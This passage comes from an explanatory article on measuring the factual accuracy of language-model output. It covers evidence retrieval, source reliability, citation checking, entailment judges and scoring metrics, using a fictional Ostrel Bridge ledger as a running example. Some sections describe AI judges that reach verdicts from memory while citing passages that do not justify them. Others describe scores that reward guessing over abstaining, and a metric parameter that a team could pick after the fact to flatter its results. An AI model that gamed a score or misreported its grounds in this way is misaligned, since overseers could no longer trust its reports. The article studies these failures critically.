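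For AVeriTeC's real-world claims, many of the web pages the annotators cited were missing from the archived collection, so no search of it could find them. The collection held every cited page for only 39 of the 99 claims whose annotations cited a web page, and one search put every cited page into the judge's evidence packet for six claims. The judge's accuracy with that search was 36%, compared with 65% when it received the annotators' written answers. That comparison overstates the harm from searching, because raw pages are also harder to read than an annotator's answer.

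More searching did not help. One procedure planned several questions per claim and proposed follow-up queries, using over four times as many model calls as a single search. Across the three datasets, it corrected 18 verdicts and made 16 correct ones wrong. An agent that chose its own searches found complete evidence for 98 of the 128 Wikipedia claims but kept it in the final packet for only 85. These tests all used one small model with 9 billion parameters, so a stronger model might use the extra searches better.

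### Old, copied and unreliable sources

Evidence that is easy to find may be out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined the reference answers in five popular benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023. One answer still gave China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. Depending on the benchmark, 24% to 64% of the reference answers to questions whose answers change over time were outdated by July 2025. These figures are approximate because the researchers found the current answers with an automatic search that human reviewers judged to be right about 90% of the time.

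Outdated reference answers cause correct answers to be marked wrong. This happened to GPT-4o-mini on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. Old passages can also mislead the model that reads them. In one benchmark, each question comes with a passage. Without the passages, a small Qwen model agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the old answers. With them, it agreed with the old answers 12.2 points more often than with current facts. Old sources in a packet can mislead a judge in the same way, so the ledger should record the date of each source and of the search. If the road authority published its data sheet before a neighbouring county opened a longer bridge, the sheet can't show which bridge is the longest today.

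When pages copy an error from one another, the error looks better supported than it is. Suppose a tourist website misreports the year the Ostrel Bridge opened as 1913 and three travel blogs copy it, while the county register gives 1931. A search returns all five pages. Boonsanong and colleagues' credibility score weights every piece of evidence equally, so 1913 would score 80% because four of the five pages support it. If the ledger counted those four pages as one source, the score would be 50%, and the row would correctly show a disagreement between two sources. Repetition may also sway a model that reads the pages without calculating a score.

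Detecting copies takes some work because they rarely cite the original. Saeed and Razniewski exclude Wikipedia and its mirror sites from their web searches, so that Wikipedia isn't used as evidence for its own claims. They also measured how similar Grokipedia's articles were to Wikipedia's, using a scale from 0 to 1 that compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to unusual words. Grokipedia's articles scored 0.49 and gpt-5-mini's scored 0.26. The higher score suggests that Grokipedia's articles were rewritten from Wikipedia, but doesn't prove it for any one article. A ledger that counted Wikipedia and Grokipedia as independent sources would probably often count the same source twice.

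Machine-written pages can also introduce errors. Wikipedia contradicted 1.8% of the claims that Saeed and Razniewski took from Grokipedia, and neither confirmed nor contradicted another 19.1%. A judge that accepted Grokipedia as evidence would mark all of these claims as supported. The excluded sites therefore include Perplexity, an AI answer engine, as well as social media. Saeed and Razniewski scored 133 of the remaining websites for quality from 0 to 100, and fetched full pages only from those with at least 60. *Britannica* scored 100, the news agency Reuters 94 and the health site WebMD 72.

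Scores like these are crude. An unlisted site scores 70 if its address ends in .org, which almost anyone can register, but 35 if it has an ordinary commercial address, however careful its writers are. Under strict selection, 28% of the sampled subjects without a Wikipedia article had no usable web evidence. A reputable site can also be wrong about a particular fact. It is safer to record the source and its type in the row, and to look for an original document when the claim matters, than to decide the verdict by the site's reputation.

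### Silence is not refutation

Even a good source leaves most things out, so Saeed and Razniewski's checking prompt tells the judge that "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence." The judge may mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence contains a positive statement that is incompatible with it. Evidence that a school was founded in 1850 refutes the claim that it opened in 1920. If the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris and teaches art, the verdict is "insufficient", which corresponds to missing evidence in the bridge ledger.

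The prompt includes worked examples because models tend to confuse "refuted" with "insufficient". A program also changes "refuted" to "insufficient" if the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". It changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts. A person reviewed 99 verdicts, 33 with each label, and agreed with 94% of the insufficient ones, 88% of the supported ones and 82% of the refuted ones.

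Saeed and Razniewski applied this rule to a random sample from about a million articles that gpt-5-mini had written from memory. For the 567 sampled subjects with a Wikipedia article, 68.4% of the claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% had insufficient evidence. Combining the last two labels into "not supported" would make nearly a third of the claims look wrong, although Wikipedia contradicted very few of them.

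The share of claims with insufficient evidence grew for more obscure subjects. The project began with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush and followed links outwards. One link away, 94% of claims were supported and 4% had insufficient evidence. Six links away, the figures were 56% and 43%, while the refuted share never rose above 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that evidence is scarcer for obscure subjects, and that the model does not make more false claims about them.

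That conclusion goes further than the ledger supports. Sources will seldom explicitly contradict an invented detail about a little-known chemist, because nobody has written about the matter. The share of false claims in the sample could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, even if every verdict is correct. Some of the claims marked insufficient are surely true, but the ledger can't show how many, since the judge saw only the subject's own Wikipedia article. The same limitation caused the problem with the biography of Lanny Flaherty.

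The rule also has a drawback when a claim is a hoax. In four AVeriTeC cases that Pavlíček and colleagues examined, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fake news site. The fact-checkers had labelled these claims as refuted, but the judge abstained because the passages did not discuss the supposed event. Abstaining was correct under Saeed and Razniewski's rule. A ledger can keep the verdict of missing evidence and note the claim's origin in the reason column, so that readers don't mistake a hoax for an ordinary case of missing evidence.

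### Checking a citation or searching afresh

Many systems now attach links to their answers. A checker can open the cited page to see whether it supports the sentence, or ignore the link and search for the best available evidence. Checking the citation measures faithfulness to a source that the model chose, while a fresh search is closer to a test of factuality.

The results can differ in either direction. If an answer says the Ostrel Bridge opened in 1913 and links to the tourist website, the citation is accurate but the claim is false. If it says 1931 and links to a page that no longer exists, the claim is true but the citation fails. A fresh search would find the county register in both cases, but it wouldn't reveal that the reader of the second answer had no way to confirm the date.

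*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations of sources that don't exist from citations of real sources that don't support the claim. For the second kind, it summarises two benchmarks of deep-research systems, which search the web at length and write reports with references. On DRBench, which has 100 doctoral-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search. On DRACO, which has 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The benchmarks grade differently, so the gap between 94% and 65% does not mean that systems got worse.

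A human evaluation found similar results for scientific claims. In *SciTrue* (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026), two annotators checked about 300 citations from each of three systems. The source contained the cited statement, or an equivalent one, for 74.8% of citations from a search version of GPT-4o, 81.0% from Perplexity Sonar Pro, and 96.7% from SciTrue, the researchers' own system, which searches only scientific papers. Fewer than half of the other two systems' sources were scientific articles, so even an accurate citation often led to a blog or a news site.

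A citation score also depends on how much support the judge requires. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) counts a cited extract as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the sentence. By that standard, the county history is relevant to "Marta Velling designed the Ostrel Bridge and led its rebuilding", although it supports only the second half. Splitting the sentence into claims before checking the citation would show that the first half lacks support. *DEEPRUBRIC* does guard against missing citations by giving a score of zero to any sentence that needs a citation and has none.

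In deep-research systems, the model that writes the report may never have read the pages it cites. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes systems in which one model plans the work, others search and write short notes, and another turns the notes into a report. Annotators compare each sentence with the plan, the notes and a list of the web addresses that the system verified. If the model that took the notes misread a page, a sentence can match the notes and still misstate the page. Finding that mistake requires both the page and the system's record of its own work.

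## Deciding whether the evidence supports a claim

Once a claim has its packet, the judge receives both. For the row about the bridge's designer, it receives the claim "Marta Velling designed the Ostrel Bridge", the extract from the county history, and an instruction to choose one of the four verdicts using only that evidence.

Some judges return only a label and a confidence figure, while the judge in Pavlíček and colleagues' system returns a stance and a confidence for each passage, a list of the passages it relied on, an estimate of how much of the claim they cover, and a written justification. The layout of the packet can affect any of these. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented* (2026), models' accuracy fell as the prompt grew longer and also depended on where the relevant evidence appeared in it.

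### Small classifiers and general models

An entailment classifier is a model trained to predict whether one text follows from another. It takes the evidence and the claim as input and returns a probability that the evidence supports the claim, which is converted to a verdict using a cutoff. MiniCheck, the 2024 judge that did worse on split claims, is an entailment classifier trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims.

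Raising the confidence cutoff makes a classifier more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate. *Trust but Verify* (Rawte, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) changed a verdict to "not enough information" whenever the classifier's confidence was below the cutoff. When the cutoff rose from 0.7 to 0.9, one older classifier's accuracy on FEVER fell from 38% to 31%, because the higher cutoff replaced correct verdicts as well as wrong ones.

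The alternative is to prompt a general model such as GPT or Claude. This costs more, which adds up because a long answer can contain dozens of claims. When GPT-4 was the usual choice, LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* put the cost of checking its whole benchmark at up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model.

That benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, is the usual way to compare the two kinds of judge. It combines 11 datasets in which people labelled claims as supported or not supported by a document. The score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets, so guessing scores 50%. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scores 77.4%, according to *HalluGuard* (2025). *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the highest average on the leaderboard was 79.5% in mid-November 2026. The leading systems all score only about 60% on ExpertQA, one of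 the 11 datasets.

The top five places belong to "decision models", which several companies released in 2026. These models choose an answer from a fixed list and attach a probability, without writing text. Hobbs and Hinson sell a checker that combines two decision models with a general frontier model, and they also tested each component alone on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
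| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The averages are close, but the errors differ a lot. Suppose a text has 100 claims and its evidence supports 90 of them. At these rates, decision model A would accept about 84 claims and the general model about 74, so the text's measured factual precision would be about 84% or 74%, depending on the judge. An evaluator can correct the total if someone has measured the judge's error rates on similar text.

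Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave 495 LLM-AggreFact claims to Jev, a decision model, and to GPT-6 Astra. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, a difference well within chance. But Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 28. Checking a thousand claims cost about five cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra. Jev's low cost makes it a strong choice for a first pass over a large volume of text, but when one false claim in a document could do harm, the number of unsupported claims a judge accepts matters more than its balanced accuracy.

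Combining judges helps most when they agree. In Hobbs and Hinson's full test of 29,320 claims, both decision models confidently classified 5,911 claims as supported, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. Simple rules can introduce more errors than they catch. A rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones. Such a rule might well reject "about 400 metres long" because the data sheet gives 412.

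The benchmark's labels are public, so any of these models may have seen them in training, and a good average does not guarantee good results on unfamiliar material. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that MiniCheck-7B judged 71.7% of a set of financial claims correctly, and 86.7% after further training on synthetic financial examples. On two outside financial datasets, the same training added only six and four points.

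### Evidence-Ledger Adjudication

LLM-AggreFact uses yes-or-no verdicts, but a ledger needs four. Chen and colleagues tested an AI agent on all four, using 500 claims from AVeriTeC, 1,535 from the climate dataset CLIMATE-FEVER and 300 from SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with paper abstracts. They converted each dataset's labels to their own. For example, "disputed" in CLIMATE-FEVER became mixed evidence.

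The agent saw each claim, its evidence, the name of the dataset and the permitted verdicts. Chen and colleagues hid the human labels from the agent and used them only to score its verdicts. The evidence came from the datasets, and for CLIMATE-FEVER the human annotations helped select the sentences. The experiment therefore tests the agent's judgment without the errors that searching would add.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Problem claims sent back | Supported claims sent back |
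| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark everything as supported | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules based on shared words | 36.7% | 65.6% | 46.3% |
| Classifier based on word statistics | 38.3% | 72.3% | 60.8% |
| Agent | 67.6% | 88.5% | 32.8% |

Chen and colleagues compare the agent's accuracy of 0.676 with 0.383 for what they call the best baseline, the word-statistics classifier, although marking everything as supported scores very slightly higher than that classifier. The results show that matching words isn't enough for this task. But because the baselines are all weak, the results don't show whether the agent is better than MiniCheck or a plain prompt to a general model.

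The agent's results for each verdict are more informative. Precision is how often the agent was right when it gave that verdict, and recall is the share of claims labeled with that verdict that it found.

| Human label | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 67.2% (605 of 900) | 78.6% | 0.725 |
| Contradicted | 80.7% (502 of 622) | 77.8% | 0.792 |
| Missing evidence | 68.9% (428 of 621) | 53.0% | 0.599 |
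| Mixed evidence | 22.9% (44 of 192) | 38.9% | 0.289 |

The agent marked 770 claims as supported, but 165 of them should have gone back to the author, so an author who trusted that label would miss a problem in more than one claim in five. The agent sent back the other 1,565 claims, two thirds of the total, including 295 that were fine. In a better draft, sound claims would make up a larger share of those sent back. If 90 of 100 claims were sound, the same error rates would send back about 30 sound claims along with nine of the ten faulty ones. Authors might soon stop reading such a list carefully.

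Confusing one problem verdict with another does less damage, since the claim still reaches the author, but it can waste effort. Nearly half of the claims the agent marked as missing evidence had a different label, so an author might search for new sources when the packet already settled the matter. The agent was by far the weakest on mixed evidence, recognising only 44 of 192 such claims, so its ledgers are a poor guide to whether the sources disagree.

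All three datasets are public, so the model's training data may have included their claims and labels. Hiding the labels during the test doesn't rule this out. Accuracy was 84.4% on AVeriTeC and 85.3% on SciFact but only 58.7% on CLIMATE-FEVER, which has also been public since 2020, so memorization alone doesn't explain the results. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on CLIMATE-FEVER to broad climate claims that require the judge to combine several sentences. They don't name the model behind the agent, so it is hard to predict how a different model would perform.

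### Different relations under one label

Even a correct verdict of "supported" can cover several relations between a claim and its evidence. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, asked four commercial systems for a fictional company's quarterly revenue, which a report gave as "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". One answer repeated the figure, another quoted the phrase around it, a third rounded it to "over $847 million", and the fourth called it the company's "revenue". A judge would probably mark all four as supported, although only the fourth assumes that the user meant total revenue.

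Sarkar and colleagues propose that ledgers and other checking tools name the relation. Their candidates include quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on an added assumption. The entry in the county register, "Ostrel Bridge, open to traffic from 9 May 1931", could support all of these claims:

| Claim | Relation to the register |
| --- | --- |
| The register lists the bridge as "open to traffic from 9 May 1931". | Quotation |
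| Traffic could use the bridge from May 1931. | Paraphrase |
| The bridge opened before 1940. | Deduction |
| Builders had finished the bridge by May 1931. | Inference that assumes the county did not open an unfinished bridge |

A reader can check the quotation at a glance, but checking the claim about the builders takes some thought. Induction requires going further beyond the text. If someone asks whether the company is "doing well", a model has to choose which figures count and how much growth is enough, and the report contains no standard for either choice.

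This is still a proposal, and Sarkar and colleagues haven't yet tested whether annotators can apply the categories consistently. They also acknowledge that almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated assumption. A modest version already seems workable, in which the reason column states any assumption the verdict needs.

The label "not supported" can mean that the sources contradict a claim or that they lack evidence for it. An author has to correct a contradicted claim but may only need a better source for one that lacks evidence. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares every sentence of an answer with every sentence of its sources and scores each pair as +1 for support, −1 for contradiction or 0 for irrelevance. Its model, eTracer, reads the whole answer and all the sources at once, so it can combine evidence from several sentences.

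eTracer's F1 score for finding contradictions was 89.2. A version that read each pair of sentences separately, with the same underlying model and training data, scored 70.0, and the general model Qwen3-235B scored 79.8 without examples. eTracer was no better than general models at finding supporting sentences. Its lead on contradictions comes mostly from artificial cases, because the annotators found only 94 natural contradictions and Chu and colleagues had people write 3,246 more.

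They then tested the display on 30 people. With links to whole documents, participants found 27.9% of the contradictions. When the display marked only supporting sentences, they found 23.4%. When it also marked contradicting sentences, they found 51.9%, still missing almost half. Chu and colleagues suspect that a display of supporting evidence makes an answer look fully checked. The drop from 27.9% to 23.4% is too small in a study of this size to establish that, but marking only supporting sentences didn't help people find contradictions.

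### Do judges use the evidence?

A judge can reach the right verdict without the packet if it already knows the answer, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did when it judged claims from memory. An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish a judge that relies on memory from one that reads the packet carefully. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that can, called fact-ablated evaluation.

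The judge gives a verdict and cites the sentences it relied on. The tester deletes those sentences and asks for a new verdict, and repeats this for four rounds. In the bridge ledger, the judge marks the claim about Velling as contradicted and cites the county history. If the tester deletes that extract, the packet contains nothing about the designer, and the verdict should change to missing evidence.

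If *a*₀ is the judge's accuracy with all the evidence and *a*₁ its accuracy after the first deletion, still scored against the original label, then the immediate sensitivity is

*IS* = 1 − *a*₁ / *a*₀.

The score ranges from 0, for a judge that never abandons its verdict, to 1, for one that always does. The FEVER results below instead show the share of the original accuracy that remained, so a judge that depends on its evidence should be near 0.

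| Judge | Accuracy with all evidence | Share left after one deletion | Share left after four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that untrained judges rely more on memory than on the evidence. That seems too strong for Gemini and Qwen. A document often supports a claim in more than one place, so a judge may keep its verdict after the first deletion because another sentence still supports the claim. These two models changed nearly all their verdicts once four rounds of deletion had removed the alternatives. Llama kept about a third of its verdicts, which is harder to explain without memory or guessing.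 All the models are small or old, and the figures may not hold for current frontier models.

The most striking case is the fine-tuned Llama, which was almost perfectly accurate but hardly changed its answers when the evidence was deleted. This is partly because Deng and colleagues left out claims labelled "not enough information", so ordinary fine-tuning never taught the model to abstain. Their remedy, REAL, shows the model each claim twice, once with the full document and once with the evidence removed. The correct output is the verdict and its evidence in the first case, and "not enough information" with no citation in the second.

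The resulting judge also responded to deletions on three datasets that it had not trained on. On SciFact its accuracy was within a point of the ordinary fine-tuned model's, but on CLIMATE-FEVER it was 74.9% against 84.5%. Some of the ordinary model's lead on CLIMATE-FEVER may come from claims it could judge without reading the evidence. A ledger doesn't need that ability, because it is supposed to show the evidence for its verdicts.

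### Right verdicts with the wrong evidence

A judge may also read the packet and cite a passage that doesn't justify its verdict. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, call the passage that should justify a verdict its warrant. They measure the share of a judge's "supported" verdicts for which the cited passage really does entail the claim:

*WSP* = supported verdicts with a passage that entails the claim / all supported verdicts.

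Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, gave the right verdict on 88.7% of FEVER claims, but its WSP was only 49.7%. Llama 3.1 had an accuracy of 67.4% and a WSP of 29.7% on DP, a dataset that pairs claims about events with retrieved evidence.

The cited passage is often about the right subject but a different date, quantity or action from the one in the claim. Judges also wrongly combine separate passages. Suppose one page mentions Velling's work on the Ostrel Bridge and another says that Velling designed a bridge in 1931. A judge might combine them to support "Velling designed the Ostrel Bridge", but neither page says this, and the 1931 design could be for another bridge.

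The size of the gap is uncertain because another entailment classifier decides whether the passage is good enough. Dey and Collomosse checked this classifier on FEVER and SciFact, which have human labels. When it accepted a passage, its decision matched the human label 98% of the time. But for verdicts from a plain prompt, it accepted only 59% of the passages it should have. A WSP of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half the verdicts were unjustified. The measure is better for comparing judges than for estimating how often each one is wrong.

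Some benchmarks require both the right verdict and the right evidence, but their combined score can hide which of the two improved. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) examined a case on FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims with evidence from Wikipedia's text and tables. A system earns credit for a claim only if its verdict is right and its submitted evidence includes a complete set recorded by annotators. Chen and Li ran the same four trained judges on evidence from an older retrieval system, DCUF, and a newer one, UnifEE. They saved the verdicts, then scored each set of verdicts with each set of evidence.

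| Verdicts based on | Scored with DCUF evidence | Scored with UnifEE evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DCUF evidence | 32.41 | 40.33 |
| UnifEE evidence | 32.94 | 42.02 |

Switching entirely to UnifEE raises the score by 9.61 points, and most of that gain comes from better evidence. Attaching the new evidence to the old verdicts raises the score by 7.92 points. Replacing the verdicts first adds 0.53 points, and the new evidence then adds 9.08. The accuracy of the verdicts themselves rose by 1.96 points. The judges never used "not enough information", so the shares of the gain from evidence and verdicts could differ for a judge that does.

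Better evidence is useful because it gives a reader of the ledger something sound to inspect, but a developer who reports only the combined score could easily mistake it for better judgement. A developer who saves both the verdicts and the evidence from each run can tell the two apart without calling the model again.

### Requiring quotations and removing them

The most practical way to address these problems is to make the judge quote the words that decide the verdict. A program can then confirm that the quotation occurs in the packet, and a different model can check whether it establishes the whole claim. Dey and Collomosse's similar method, SIFT, extracts exact quotations for the who, what, when, where, why and how of a claim, then compares them with the full claim before deciding the verdict.

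Without that last comparison, judging the pieces separately lowered Gemma's accuracy on FEVER by 27.6 points, and SIFT recovered about half of such losses overall. With Qwen3-14B, the largest model tested, SIFT lowered accuracy on FEVER from 95.1% to 94.0% compared with a plain prompt, but raised WSP from 55.3% to 79.1%. Losing a point of accuracy seems acceptable in exchange for verdicts that a reader can check. Smaller models lost more accuracy, including a drop of seven points for Llama on FEVER.

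The judge should still read the full passages before it quotes from them. When Rawte and colleagues gave their classifiers only short extracts, the best accuracy on FEVER fell from 48% to 39%. Summaries and earlier notes can also cause the judge to miss faults. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges that received a faulty record along with the documents missed faults they had caught from the documents alone. When warned that the record might be wrong, three of the four judges went back to checking the documents, but their false alarms also returned.

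Pavlíček and colleagues enforce part of this with a program that checks the judge's reply. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" stands only if the judge assigned the matching stance to at least one passage with a confidence of 0.6 or more. A "supported" verdict also requires the judge to report that the evidence covers the claim. If the judge found passages on both sides, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". For claims about what someone said, a second call to the model checks who said it, what they said and when. Any verdict that breaks a rule becomes "not enough information". The rules catch inconsistent replies, but they miss a misread passage if the rest of the reply is consistent with the misreading.

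Whoever runs the ledger can also use Deng and colleagues' test, which is to delete the quotation and ask the judge again. If the judge switches to "missing evidence", the original verdict depended on the quotation. If it keeps the verdict and quotes another passage that passes the same checks, the claim has additional support. If it keeps the verdict without a valid quotation, the verdict probably came from memory, and the row should be marked "missing evidence". The test at least doubles the amount of judging, so it makes sense for a sample of rows or for the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

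A quotation can pass all of these checks and still mislead, because the surrounding text may reject what it says. Suppose the county history read "An early guidebook states that Marta Velling designed the Ostrel Bridge. The guidebook is mistaken." The words "Marta Velling designed the Ostrel Bridge" would be an exact quotation that entails the claim, and deleting them would change the verdict, as the test requires. Dey and Collomosse treat this as a separate kind of failure that SIFT does not solve, so the packet needs to include the sentences on either side of any quotation.

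## Turning verdicts into a score

A developer who has built ledgers for two versions of a model needs to reduce the verdicts to a few numbers. Most start with factual precision. With *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones,

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*).

The formula doesn't count what an answer leaves out. Precision rises when a model drops a false claim, but it also rises when the model drops a group of mostly true claims, if that group is less accurate than the rest of the answer. An answer that makes only one correct claim scores 100%, even without the trivial and repeated claims that Jiang and colleagues used to inflate the measure.

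### F1@K and the choice of K

Wei and colleagues, who built SAFE, therefore added a term for how much the answer tells the reader. Their score, F1@K, depends on a number *K*, which is how many supported facts a reader wants. Recall at *K* is

*R*_K = min(*S*/*K*, 1),

so it grows with each supported claim until the answer has *K* of them, then stays at 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and this recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

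F1@K = 2*P* *R*_K / (*P* + *R*_K).

An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

Suppose an intervention makes a model more careful. Its answer to a question has 20 supported and 5 unsupported claims before the intervention, and 9 supported and 1 unsupported after it.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported claims | 20 | 9 |
| Unsupported claims | 5 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.90 |
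| F1@20 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| F1@9 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

For a reader who wants 20 facts, the first answer has a recall of 1, so its score is 2 × 0.80 × 1 / 1.80 = 0.89. The second has 9 of the 20, a recall of 0.45, so its score is 2 × 0.90 × 0.45 / 1.35 = 0.60. For a reader who wants 9 facts, both answers have a recall of 1, and the second scores higher because it is more precise.

The second answer scores higher at *K* = 10, but the first scores higher at *K* = 11. When an answer has fewer than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*S* + *N* + *K*), so the second answer scores 18/20 = 0.90 at *K* = 10 and 18/21 = 0.86 at *K* = 11. The first scores 0.89 at both. A team could make its intervention look good by picking a *K* of 10 or less after seeing the ledgers. It is safer to choose *K* in advance, based on what users need, and to report the score at a few other values too.

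The simplified formula also shows that, below *K*, adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current F1@K. For the second answer at *K* = 20, that chance must be above 30%, whereas it would have to be above 90% to raise expected precision. A large *K* therefore rewards a model for adding claims that are more likely to be wrong than right.

F1@K also counts all supported claims equally. Ten true details about the paint on the Ostrel Bridge give full recall at *K* = 10, even if the user asked about the bridge's history. Measuring coverage requires a list of the facts that a good answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, define recall as the share of all relevant, correct facts that appear in the answer. Nobody has that complete set, so they use a checklist instead. A judge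 marks each item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it, and recall is the share marked consistent.

They built each checklist by sampling eight answers from the model they were about to train, keeping the claims that Wikipedia supported, and removing duplicates and unimportant items. This suits their purpose of rewarding the model for stating what it already knows. It would be too lenient as a measure of coverage, because the checklist can't include facts the model never produced. An evaluator would do better to write the checklist from outside sources.

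### Wrong claims and wrong answers

Someone who relies on a single answer may care less about the share of claims that are wrong than about the chance that this answer contains a serious error. If every claim has the same chance *e* of being seriously wrong, and the errors are independent, then the share of answers with *n* claims that contain at least one serious error is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* at 2%, this comes to 18% of answers with 10 claims, 64% of answers with 50 and 87% of answers with 100. If two models are equally accurate per claim, the one that writes long reports will still produce far more faulty documents than the one that writes short notes.

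In practice, errors cluster within answers. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get a whole biography wrong. If 100 answers contain 20 claims each and 40 of the 2,000 claims are wrong, the claim-level error rate is 2%. The number of faulty answers could be anywhere from 2, if every claim in them is wrong, to 40, if no answer has more than one error. An evaluator therefore can't calculate that number from the claim-level rate and has to count the faulty answers in the ledgers.

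Both answers in the example above contain an unsupported claim, so both fail a strict answer-level test. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of answers like the earlier one (25 claims, 20% unsupported) would have no unsupported claims, compared with 35% of answers like the later one (10 claims, 10% unsupported). Some of that improvement comes from length alone, since cutting the answers to 10 claims without improving accuracy would raise the share to 11%. An answer-level score should therefore be reported with the average number of claims per answer.

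Harvey LAB-AA, another Artificial Analysis benchmark listed on the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, scores whole documents across 120 legal tasks. Judges compare each document with the task's sources, and a document that meets every other criterion still gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination. That seems right for legal work, where one invented precedent can ruin a filing. The rule needs the word "material", though, because without it a sound contract would get no credit if it misspelt a street name.

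Kalai and colleagues likewise treat any response with one or more falsehoods as an error, which keeps their mathematics simple. They add that counting the errors would be natural for open-ended requests such as biographies. When nearly every long answer contains a falsehood, a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish good models from bad ones.

Claim-level scores can be averaged in two ways. Suppose one answer has 36 supported claims out of 40 and another has 2 out of 4. Averaging the two precisions gives 70%, while pooling all 44 claims gives 86%. Pooling gives longer answers more weight. If a model writes long answers on easy subjects and short ones on hard subjects, its pooled score will be higher than the average precision of the answers seen by a user who asks about both equally often.

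### Importance weights

Between counting every claim equally and failing the whole answer for one mistake, an evaluator can give claim *i* a weight *wᵢ*:

weighted precision = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is 1 if the claim is supported and 0 otherwise. Suppose a driver asks whether a heavy lorry may cross the Ostrel Bridge. The model wrongly answers yes and adds four true details about the bridge's history. Ordinary precision is 80%. If the claim about the lorry has a weight of 6 and each detail a weight of 1, weighted precision is 4 out of 10, or 40%, which is much closer to how the driver would rate the answer.

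Core, the claim-selection method from Jiang and colleagues, weights claims by how surprising they are unless users supply their own weights. Jiang and colleagues also describe a version that multiplies each weight by a relevance judgement of 0 or 1, so claims from sentences irrelevant to the question get zero weight. In the lorry example, that version could drop the four historical details and leave a score of zero.

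Anyone who sets weights after seeing the verdicts can push the score in either direction, so a person or model should assign them from the question and the claims alone, before the judging starts. Splitting a claim into several rows should not change its total weight. If a splitter turns the claim about the lorry into three rows, each should get a weight of 2, or the same mistake will count three times as much.

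### Whether missing evidence is an error

The *N* in the precision formula can combine very different verdicts. The original bridge ledger's precision rises from 25% to 50% if only supported and contradicted claims count.

Precision can depend heavily on how we count claims with missing evidence. For the articles that gpt-5-mini wrote from memory, Saeed and Razniewski's verdicts give a precision of 68.4% if those claims count as errors and 98.3% if they are excluded.

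If the ledger measures faithfulness, missing evidence should count as an error, because a summary should make only claims that its source supports. If the ledger measures factuality, missing evidence may only mean that the search was poor or the subject obscure. Li and colleagues train their truthfulness model only on supported and refuted claims, leaving out those with too little information to judge. This makes sense for training, because such claims give no reliable signal in either direction.

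Leaving these claims out of a published score is riskier, because a model could then improve its score by making claims that nobody can check, such as what a minor official privately thought in 1890. Counting them all as false would instead reward a model for sticking to subjects that Wikipedia covers well. A factuality ledger can avoid both problems by giving a range, from the score if every claim with missing evidence is false to the score if every one is true. If the range is too wide to be useful, searching more thoroughly for evidence on a random sample of those claims will narrow it.

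### Scoring abstention

These scores handle empty answers badly. When a response makes no claims, precision is undefined (zero divided by zero) and F1@K is zero, the same as when every claim is false. F1@K therefore doesn't reward answering "I don't know" over making false claims.

Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks typically give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

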